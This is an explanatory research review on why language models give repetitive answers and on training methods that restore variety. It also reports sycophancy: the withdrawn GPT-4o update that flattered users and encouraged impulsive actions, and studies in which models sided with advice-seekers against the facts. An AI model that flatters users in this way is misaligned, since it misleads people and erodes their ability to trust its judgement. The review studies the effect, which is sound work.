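A request such as "write a metaphor about time" has many good answers. If a released model gives nearly the same one every time, something other than the request has determined the choice. Anyone can check for this repetition without access to the model's training by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the replies.

### Metaphors about time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this on a large scale. They filtered real chatbot conversations to get about 26,000 requests with no single correct answer, and used 100 of them for their main tests. Each of 25 language models answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They then converted the answers to embeddings and measured the similarity of each pair, where 1 means the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

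For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When plotted, the metaphors about time formed two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

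A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret, though. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a rough length, so they are fairly similar even if they express different ideas. The team therefore took the original answers from 43 of the models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

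When a language model labelled the idea in each answer, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 per cent of them had a similarity above 0.8. When a clustering algorithm grouped the answers' embeddings instead, the median was 0.72 and 32 per cent were above 0.8. So a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

Some of the original effect remains. In one of the original tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different-idea pairs. But people's answers would probably exceed the different-idea rate too, since some people would think of the same idea. Without human answers to the same requests, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap is specific to models.

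Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors directly, using a language model to list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 new answers they collected from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 of the original team's answers. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in 13.6 per cent of the new answers and 3.3 per cent of the original ones. Other metaphors, such as thieves, sculptors, glaciers and candles, were each rare, and many came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river.

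This corrects the description of two clusters, but the choice among acceptable answers is still very lopsided. The topic of time is also a favourable example for the original argument, since it drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may have kept a human habit from their pretraining text. If people also chose it four times in five, preference labels wouldn't be needed to explain the models' choice, but if people chose it only one time in five, some stage of training must have narrowed the choice. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of them and didn't use the results.

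### Scores for equally good answers

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested whether reward models recognise that several answers can be equally good. Twenty-five annotators rated each of 750 answers, and 25 compared each of 500 pairs. The paper then measured how well the average human judgment correlated with scores from six reward models, scores from language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that ordinary language models gave to the text. All three correlated less well with human ratings when the answers were similar in quality or when the annotators disagreed.

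Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training therefore overvalues one of them. That may well be true, but a lower correlation is weak evidence for it, because correlations usually fall when the range of the data shrinks. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings, and we keep only a subset of answers whose human ratings are half as spread out. Under the usual linear assumptions, the correlation falls to about 0.35, even though the reward model's errors are no larger.

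A more direct test would measure how differently a reward model scores answers with the same average human rating. *Diverging Preferences* came closer to this by looking at pairs that most annotators had called ties. Reward models still scored one response in these pairs clearly higher than the other.

### Similar content in different formats

Many equally good answers differ in format, which embeddings capture poorly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge 90 pairs of responses. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with judgments of whether two responses meant the same thing, but at only 0.14 with judgments of whether they were written the same way. The researchers therefore compared models on 25 separate measures, including wording, grammar, lists, headings and stock opening and closing phrases. They used 279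 open-ended prompts with any instructions about style or format removed.

The 18 models in the study tended to say similar things in different words, and each had its own conventions. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt differed in whether they used headings about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for answers from two different models. For stock openings, the figures were 7 and 32 per cent. The prompts didn't ask for either, so the task left these choices open, and each model made them quite consistently.

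Qiu and colleagues also compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five families of open models. Variation within models changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of these it was lower in the newer releases. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. The average difference between models in their use of lists fell by about 40 per cent, while the difference in closing phrases rose by 169 per cent.

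Models may have converged on lists because judges share a taste for them, since structured answers do well in many preference datasets. A shared taste doesn't easily explain why closing phrases diverged, because training on those judges' labels should have made the phrases more alike. The differences more likely come from the example answers that each developer uses for fine-tuning.

The researchers found some support for this in two training pipelines whose intermediate models are public, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Many of the conventions became pronounced during fine-tuning on examples. Training on preferences then strengthened some and weakened others. It also brought the content of the two models' answers closer together, reducing the embedding distance from 0.25 to 0.17. Both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they aren't independent cases. The comparison across years has a different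 weakness, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and architecture.

### Character names and random picks

It is easier to study a choice that we can count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages and measured how often characters shared a first name. If a collection has N characters and name i belongs to c_i of them, the chance that two characters drawn at random have the same name is

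Σ c_i (c_i − 1) / [ N (N − 1) ].

With an ordinary prompt, this came to 7.3 per cent on average, about the same as for a writer who used only 14 names equally often. When the researchers banned the names each model was known to use most, the models repeated new names instead. So the repetition doesn't seem to depend on particular names like Elara or Elias.

The favourites also differ between companies. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT named a character Elara Voss in 23 per cent of its outputs, while Anthropic's Claude used a fixed pair of characters in 23 per cent and Google's Gemini used a fixed pair in 37 per cent. It's hard to think of a human preference that would lead each company's model to favour different characters. These characters have since appeared on websites, in fake customer testimonials and in self-published novels. If developers train later models on such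 text, the names could become familiar even though nobody chose them.

Elara is a fine name for a character, so a judge who reads a single story has no reason to object to it. The problem is repetition, which becomes visible only when someone reads a hundred stories. An ordinary preference label compares only two responses, so it can't penalise repetition across the model's stories.

A request for a random choice also has several equally good answers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote 200 tasks that ask a model to pick at random among equivalent options, half of them in text and half with images. They gave each task to each of seven models 50 times and told the models to output only their choice, without reasoning first. Any single pick is correct, but the 50 picks should be spread fairly evenly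 across the options.

None of the models chose evenly among the options. In the most extreme cases, a model chose one option 97 per cent of the time, when an even split would have given 25 per cent. The researchers summarise the spread with an index that is 1 when the picks are perfectly even and 0 when a model always picks the same option. If one of four options gets 97 per cent and the others get 1 per cent each, the index is about 0.12. On the English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.11, GPT 5.1 averaged 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.78.

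Kimi's average on the text tasks fell to 0.18 when the questions were in Chinese. A settled preference should not depend so much on the language of the question, so these picks probably don't reflect values. They resemble the shoppers' picks among identical stockings. We don't know what causes them. The model may have seen one option more often in its pretraining text, or a later stage of training may have rewarded confident, consistent answers and made a slight tendency much stronger.

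### Tracing a habit to its source

To find the cause of a habit, researchers need to know when in training it appeared. Before their experiments on judges, Juzek and Ward tried to work this out for overused words such as "delve". They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write its own versions of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020, and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more than the human authors had.

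These words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's versions, so their frequency in ordinary text probably doesn't explain the overuse. Juzek and Ward couldn't inspect ChatGPT's training, so they used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 as a substitute. They measured how much uncertainty each version had about the next word, on average, in both sets of abstracts:

| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT's abstracts |
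|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Llama 2 chat model | 1.05 | 0.89 |

The two sets of abstracts were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat model. This suggests that the style arose after pretraining. But Meta had trained the chat model on example answers as well as with RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in more than the 21 words.

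Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, learned more because they studied a model with public training data. They first collected 20,000 stories from four small models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent, and a character called Elias in 26.5 per cent.

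They then searched the training data of the Allen Institute's model, OLMo 3. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in later training data | The models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

A general preference for the familiar doesn't explain this well, because human readers have seldom come across the name Elara, which is very rare in pretraining text. The river metaphor may come from old human writing, but this story pattern seems to come from a later stage of training.

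The data used after pretraining included 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. About two-thirds of those 3,053 were example answers for fine-tuning, so demonstrations can bring in a choice, as well as preference labels. But the share of stories containing the words rose in the later stages, from 3.0 per cent among the example answers to 8.0 per cent among the preferred responses in preference pairs and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

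Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in the preferred response of each pair, so those percentages don't show that judges liked lighthouses. The labels gave the words no advantage if 8 per cent of the rejected stories also contained them, but may have given them a large one if only 2 per cent did.

It's also unclear how a pattern found in under 4 per cent of the training stories came to dominate the output. The formula for ideal training shows that this doesn't require a strong preference. If a reference model writes stories with this pattern 3.9 per cent of the time, a score advantage of about 0.52 points would raise that to 88 per cent at β = 0.1. The advantage would be that large if 63 in 100 judges preferred these stories.

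Alternatively, the starting share may already have been much higher for this request. Many of the training stories were fan fiction, whose prompts would often specify the characters. A bare request to "write a story" may be closest to the few examples with a generic hero in a generic place. Hamilton and Mimno offer a third explanation, that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. If so, the developer's caution would have favored Elias by ruling out other characters.

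Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this tracing an "end-to-end attribution", but it shows only that the pattern was in the data. A causal test would be to remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model. A test that takes less compute would be to generate a thousand stories with the version of OLMo 3 saved after fine-tuning on examples. If half of them already had lighthouses, preference labels couldn't be the main cause.

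Outsiders can't run either test on Claude, Gemini or GPT because they see only the finished model, not the example answers, the rejected responses or the versions saved between stages. If half of a closed model's stories contain a lighthouse, the cause could be judges who liked it, demonstrations, pretraining text, or an optimiser that amplified a slight initial advantage. Finding the same pattern in OLMo 3 makes a shared source plausible, perhaps public datasets that several developers use or the outputs of one another's models, but doesn't identify it.

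### The GPT-4o update

Developers have these records, and OpenAI described some of what it found in its own in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after a failed update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

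The update had combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and didn't attribute the behaviour to a single cause, even though it had access to the training records.

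Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model based on the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

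The user trial was a poor check on this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, that tendency raises both the reward in training and the trial's results. The testers' unease was more informative because they were asking whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, not only whether they liked its answers.

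In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks just after reading an answer, but the same user might judge the answer differently a week later, after acting on it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes, citing the GPT-5 system card, that OpenAI has since used a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

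### When flattery overrides quality

Depending on how the reward signals are weighted, flattery can decide between two equally good answers or make a worse answer win. Suppose a user asks whether to send an angry resignation email tonight. One answer advises waiting until morning, and the other encourages the user to send it. The first scores 0.5 points higher for quality, and the second scores 1 point higher for user approval.

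If quality makes up 80 per cent of the reward and approval 20 per cent, the cautious answer scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points higher than the cheerful one. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, the cheerful answer scores 0.1 points higher. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, ideal training would lead it to give the cautious answer 88 per cent of the time under the first weighting and 27 per cent under the second.

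Now suppose both answers advise waiting, but one begins by praising the user's courage. If the praise makes no difference to quality, that answer wins under any weighting that gives approval some influence. When flattery only breaks ties like this, it does little harm beyond adding a wasted sentence. A developer who sees only this harmless form may not realise that a modest change in the weights is enough to make the model give bad advice. OpenAI's explanation, that new signals diluted an older one, fits this pattern.

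Preference labels provide mixed evidence on whether judges favor flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Judges who prefer agreement with a correct claim are rewarding quality, so simply counting agreeable answers would overstate their preference for flattery.

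*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the remaining bias, a tendency to favour the user's position over the truth when all else is equal. One possible cause is that judges share the user's mistake and reward the answer that matches their own belief. This effect should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as users do when they click ChatGPT's thumbs-up button or vote on Chatbot Arena, than when someone else judges them. If this prediction is right, a developer who collects feedback from users because it is cheap and plentiful will also collect more of this bias. The bias doesn't have to favour agreement, because the direction in which RLHF moves a model depends on the comparison data, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses.

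Released models do seem to put agreement with the user above quality in some cases. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People who answered such requests sided with the writer 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

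By the Reddit commenters' standard, the possible answers to these posts weren't equally good, so flattery was not just breaking ties. The commenters aren't always right, though, and strangers may be harsher than a good adviser should be. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on their approval would have concluded that the flattering model was better.

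Even a careful measurement of a released product doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the ordinary chat interface and the API, which programmers use, and found different amounts of sycophancy in the two. A company can add instructions in the chat product that don't apply in the API. OpenAI made a similar change on the Sunday before it withdrew the GPT-4o update, when it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

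Even access to the labels would not always explain why a model became sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model became more sycophantic after training on preference pairs that seemed unrelated to sycophancy. The preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user to almost the same extent, with an average difference of −0.010. The paper suggests that the signal is spread thinly across many pairs. If so, a developer could read the labels one by one and find no flattery to remove.

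## What changes when the unstated preference is removed or made explicit

Developers can test whether part of a model's training causes a behavior by changing that part. If the behavior disappears, that part of training helped to produce it. For example, reversing LMArena's labels on refusals made a reward model safer, so the original labels had helped to make it unsafe. The inference is weaker when the change would remove the behavior whatever its cause, as a painkiller relieves many kinds of headache.

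### Asking for several answers at once

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same joke each time. When asked for five jokes with the probability of each, it gave five different ones. The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, so anyone can use the method without retraining the model or seeing its internal numbers.

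Asking for several replies at once increases variety because a model that always gives its most likely reply will repeat the same joke when asked for one, but will give several different jokes when asked for five. The researchers also argue that asking for probabilities leads the model to approximate the range of answers it learned in pretraining.

The test covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt, and used models from several companies. The table shows the diversity score, which is 100 per cent minus the average similarity of the responses' embeddings.

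| What the prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list of responses with their probabilities raised diversity 1.6-fold for stories and 2.1-fold for jokes, with poems in between. A plain request for five responses produced 59 to 89 per cent of that gain. In human ratings, the probabilities made a larger difference in some tasks. Poems rose from 1.90 to 2.07 on a four-point dissimilarity scale with a plain list and to 2.39 with probabilities, while jokes rose from 1.83 to 2.93 and then to 3.01.

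*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of them within its first 100 attempts when asked plainly, and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. So asking for more than one answer is the most reliable part of the method.

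The method can also lower quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models lost less, and some improved when also prompted to think step by step.

### Erased or only unlikely

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompting method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must have been able to give the recovered answers all along, but training had made them very unlikely replies to the usual request.

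*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without special prompts, based on about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models. It concludes that models with repetitive output can still write novel poems, and that their variety approaches that of human poets when the request is rare or unusual. This fits the formula for ideal training, in which a response can become extremely improbable for one prompt while the model remains able to write it for another.

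The missing third is harder to interpret. Some of it may be impossible to recover with any prompt, since *PRISM* (2026) cites analyses that trace much of the loss of diversity to post-training data and the weights learned from it. Other parts may not be worth recovering, because base models also produce rambling and broken text. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that raw diversity is misleading when many outputs are poor.

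The prompt's success is also weak evidence about why the model became repetitive. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the repetition to typicality bias among judges, but its prompt increased diversity at every stage of post-training, including after fine-tuning on example answers, before preference labels were used. Asking for five jokes would help whether the joke the model repeats came from judges, demonstrations or chance.

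### Paying more for the rarer answer

Changing the training objective gives a sharper test, because a researcher can alter the treatment of ties and leave everything else alone. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm finds the one that the reference model considers most likely, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

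R(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. For good answers, the extra term is larger when the reference model gives the answer less often. This exactly cancels π_ref(y) in the formula for the ideal trained model, so all good answers end up equally likely. If the reference model is nine times as likely to give one good answer as another and β is 0.1, the rarer answer gets 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, more points than the common one.

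The team first trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to give. Optimal training would have kept the original odds, so this is another case of training falling short of its optimum. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and were still correct. Neither version used a judge, so the collapse came from the objective and the starting model.

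The gains were smaller on creative requests to a chatbot, where a reward model scored the answers. The ordinary GRPO run produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. MARA produced 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with a reversed form of it, with standard errors of about 0.25. Neither version improved embedding diversity. MARA scored higher on a second reward model that the team hadn't used in training, so the extra variety in wording and kinds of answer didn't visibly reduce quality.

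MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. Every answer that passes gets a reward based on R(z), regardless of its own score. With a threshold of 0.8, answers scoring 0.81 and 0.99 become equally likely. When the range of scores is unknown, the team sets the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch, so the engineer who picks the percentile decides which answers count as tied.

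### Dividing by frequency

Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling to break the feedback loop that makes common answers even more common. The method divides the reward for an outcome by how often the model currently produces it. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts reach outcome A and 4 reach outcome B, and each attempt is worth one point before scaling. After scaling, each attempt that reaches A is worth 1/0.75, or about 1.33 points, and each that reaches B is worth 1/0.25, or 4 points. Both outcomes then total 16 points, so A no longer gets more total reward for being more common.

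With this change, the model kept reaching both end points in the grid world with 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. Because the change acts directly on the feedback loop, this result is good evidence that the loop caused the collapse there. The model still settled on a few paths to each end point, because the change applied only to where a path ended.

The team also trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured what share of the solutions each trained model could find:

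| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Rebuilding 3D shapes from a view of the top | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The 43.9 per cent came from the best of 15 combinations of settings. With the same limit on the reward for a rare outcome, it fell to 25.6 per cent when the team doubled the group size from 16 attempts to 32, then rose to 42.2 per cent with 64. All 15 combinations beat ordinary GRPO, though with groups of four the improvement was under two points.

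Both teams also tested their methods on designing drug molecules, by modifying an existing algorithm called REINVENT. MARA found about 4 per cent more good molecules than REINVENT on each of two tasks at the lower of two quality thresholds. Inverse probability scaling found 29 per cent more than REINVENT on one task, and on the other it found 1,478 good molecules while REINVENT found one. That second comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. In GX-Chen's experiments, REINVENT needed about 1,430 evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules on the task of the same name, but in Sinha's it hadn't found 100 after 5,000, so the two baselines must have differed in some way.

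Without a KL penalty, inverse probability scaling aims to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. Answers with equal rewards appear equally often, but an answer worth half a point appears half as often as one worth a full point. This suits searching for hypotheses better than giving medical advice. The method also requires someone to define when two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy when the responses are graphs but hard when they are paragraphs.

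### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

MARA and inverse probability scaling concern answers with a known reward. When judges supply the reward, there is also the problem of a small lean that training amplifies. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It equals the cross-entropy between the trained model and the reference model, which is high when the trained model writes things the reference model finds unlikely, minus the trained model's entropy, which is high when its answers are varied. Their Soft Preference Learning gives each part its own weight. If η is the weight on entropy and β the weight on cross-entropy, the ideal model becomes

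π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp( r(y)/η ).

Setting η equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. In the earlier example, the judges prefer A by 55 to 45 and the reference model uses A 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary training at β = 1 gives A a 12 per cent share. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, the share is about 50 per cent, close to the judges' split. If the reference model used A half the time, the share would be exactly 55 per cent.

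A developer could use the same formula to offset typicality bias. If familiarity adds α · log π_ref(y) to the score, the exponent on the reference model becomes (β + α)/η, which is 1 when η = β + α. In the coffee-joke example, with α and β both 0.05, setting η to 0.1 lowers the probability of the most common joke from 33 per cent to its original 19 per cent. But the larger η also weakens the effect of real differences in quality, because it scales down the whole score and not only the part that rewards familiar wording. A true quality advantage of 0.1 points multiplies a joke's odds by 2.7, compared with 7.4 in ordinary training.

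Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, using the version that trains directly on preference labels. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the ordinary model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the odds of each next token, made the stories more varied but filled some with non-words. Soft Preference Learning also made them more varied, with much less damage to the text.

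On the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat ordinary training by 10 per cent and the best temperature setting by 4 per cent. Ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems, where repeating the method most likely to work is a good strategy.

Slocum and colleagues got their best results with η between β and 1, so matching the judges' split exactly wasn't ideal in practice. They suggest that some of the disagreement among judges is error, and that exaggerating the majority view cancels mistakes as a vote would. The right value of η therefore depends on why the judges disagreed, which we can't tell from the split alone.

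### Fine-tuning towards a human level of variety

All these methods need a standard for how much variety to aim for. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use human responses as that standard. They measure how often two independent responses to the same prompt match, then divide the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's responses are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

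Suppose 90 per cent of people give one answer to a survey question and 10 per cent give another. Two random people agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with itself every time, so its ratio is 1/0.82, or 1.22. A model that splits its answers evenly agrees with itself half the time, so its ratio is 0.5/0.82, or 0.61. The second model looks diverse, but it gives the minority answer five times as often as people do.

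The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers from three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough human answers, all four came close to 1, the human level, on every survey. The researchers then repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, counting partial similarity between programs as well as exact matches. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved both the low and the high ones towards 1.

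This counts against the idea that language models are repetitive by nature, or that training on examples always narrows them. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that has learned the human distribution almost perfectly must therefore have almost as much variety as that distribution. The guarantee is weak unless the two distributions are very close, since a divergence of 0.01 still permits a gap of 0.1.

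The ratio doesn't show whether the model gives the right answers. If people split 70 to 30 and the model splits 30 to 70, the ratio is still exactly 1. Fine-tuning also copies human choices indiscriminately. If most people write sleep advice in bullets because chatbots have made them used to it, a perfectly calibrated model will reproduce that habit.

### Asking people about the part they left out

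The methods so far can restore variety, but they can't separate values from habits, because they collect no new evidence of what anyone wants. Removing inconsistent annotators doesn't separate them either, since a habit can be consistent. To tell them apart, a developer has to go back to the annotators for more evidence.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do this with robots. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. A standard learning method would treat that inattention as evidence that the distance doesn't matter much. The new method first sorts the task's features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features that were demonstrated consistently. For relevant features that got little attention, it discards its estimates and starts from complete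 uncertainty. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have a weight near zero.

The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better. Its uncertainty is now mostly about the neglected features, so the most informative pairs differ mainly in those. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

In simulations of two tasks, the method beat standard preference learning by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one configuration. In a later study, 12 people each tried both the old and the new starting assumptions, with and without an explanation. After ten questions per task, the new assumptions and the explanation had each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate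 effects.

The participants weren't expressing their own preferences, though. The researchers told them the goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the person, and measured how well the robot recovered those goals. They also told the robot which feature was missing. So the study shows that targeted questions can recover a known preference efficiently, but not that they can distinguish a person's values from habits.

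Naming a feature may also change the answer. If someone constructs preferences from whatever is salient, "please focus on the distance" could make them care about distance, as well as reveal that they already did. Explanations made the questions easier, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. In some simulations, learning from guided answers improved at first and then got worse, because the robot learned about the neglected feature but not how to trade it off against the rest.

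A developer could do something similar for the sleep answers. After finding that nearly all the sampled pairs had bullets, the developer could show judges pairs that differ only in format. This would show whether the judges are indifferent to format or have a preference that nobody had asked about. To learn whether the judges endorse the preference, the developer would have to put it into words.

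### Letting people edit the inference

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that shows people what it has inferred from their choices and lets them correct it. A language model generates reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these into a short list of dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. The system links each dimension to a direction in the embeddings of the options. When someone chooses a film, the system can report that the choice suggests they like emotional stories, and the person can accept, remove or change that statement. The system then adjusts its preference model to fit the corrected description more closely.

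The team ran two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose, a second could accept or remove the system's inferences, and a third could rate each dimension on a five-level scale. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each step improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen.

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
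|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding accept-or-remove edits | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding ratings on the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The result in the first row doesn't depend on the names themselves. A standard statistical method that finds the main ways the options differ, without naming them, predicted about as well for films and slightly less well for dilemmas. Naming the differences has the advantage of letting people dispute them.

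The accept-or-remove result for films is the most relevant to the difference between values and habits. Edits didn't improve predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the edited summary of their tastes. They may have poor insight into what they like, or they may have described the tastes they endorse while their choices followed habit. Someone who wants to watch more serious films but usually picks comedies would edit the summary towards serious films and make its predictions worse. If values and habits differ, an edit that correctly states a value should often predict the next choice badly, so predictive accuracy is the wrong test of whether the edit was right.

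Choice blindness suggests a third possibility, that people approve of almost any plausible description presented as theirs. Researchers could test this by planting a few false inferences in the description, just as they could test judges by showing them a false record of their past choices. They could also ask people whether they want an assistant to act on the edited description, and ask again after they have used one that does for a few weeks.

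The team hasn't yet tested the system this way on chatbot answers. They extracted dimensions for them, including conciseness and structure, but these captured only 6 per cent of the variation among responses, compared with about 15 per cent for films and dilemmas. A judge could reject the inference "you prefer structured answers", but most of the differences between responses would still be unexplained.

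### When one consistent answer is better

Variety isn't always an improvement. A company that feeds a model's output into another program needs the same format every time, and a person who talks to an assistant every day may want a steady tone. In these cases, sticking to one good option matters more than which option the model uses.

Safety gives a stronger reason. Suppose a developer would accept either of two replies to a risky request, a plain refusal or a refusal with some general background. If the model gives the second reply 10 per cent of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Users can keep asking until they get the most permissive reply, so the developer has to judge the whole range by that reply. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity can also preserve harmful or poor answers if the reward doesn't penalise them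 enough.

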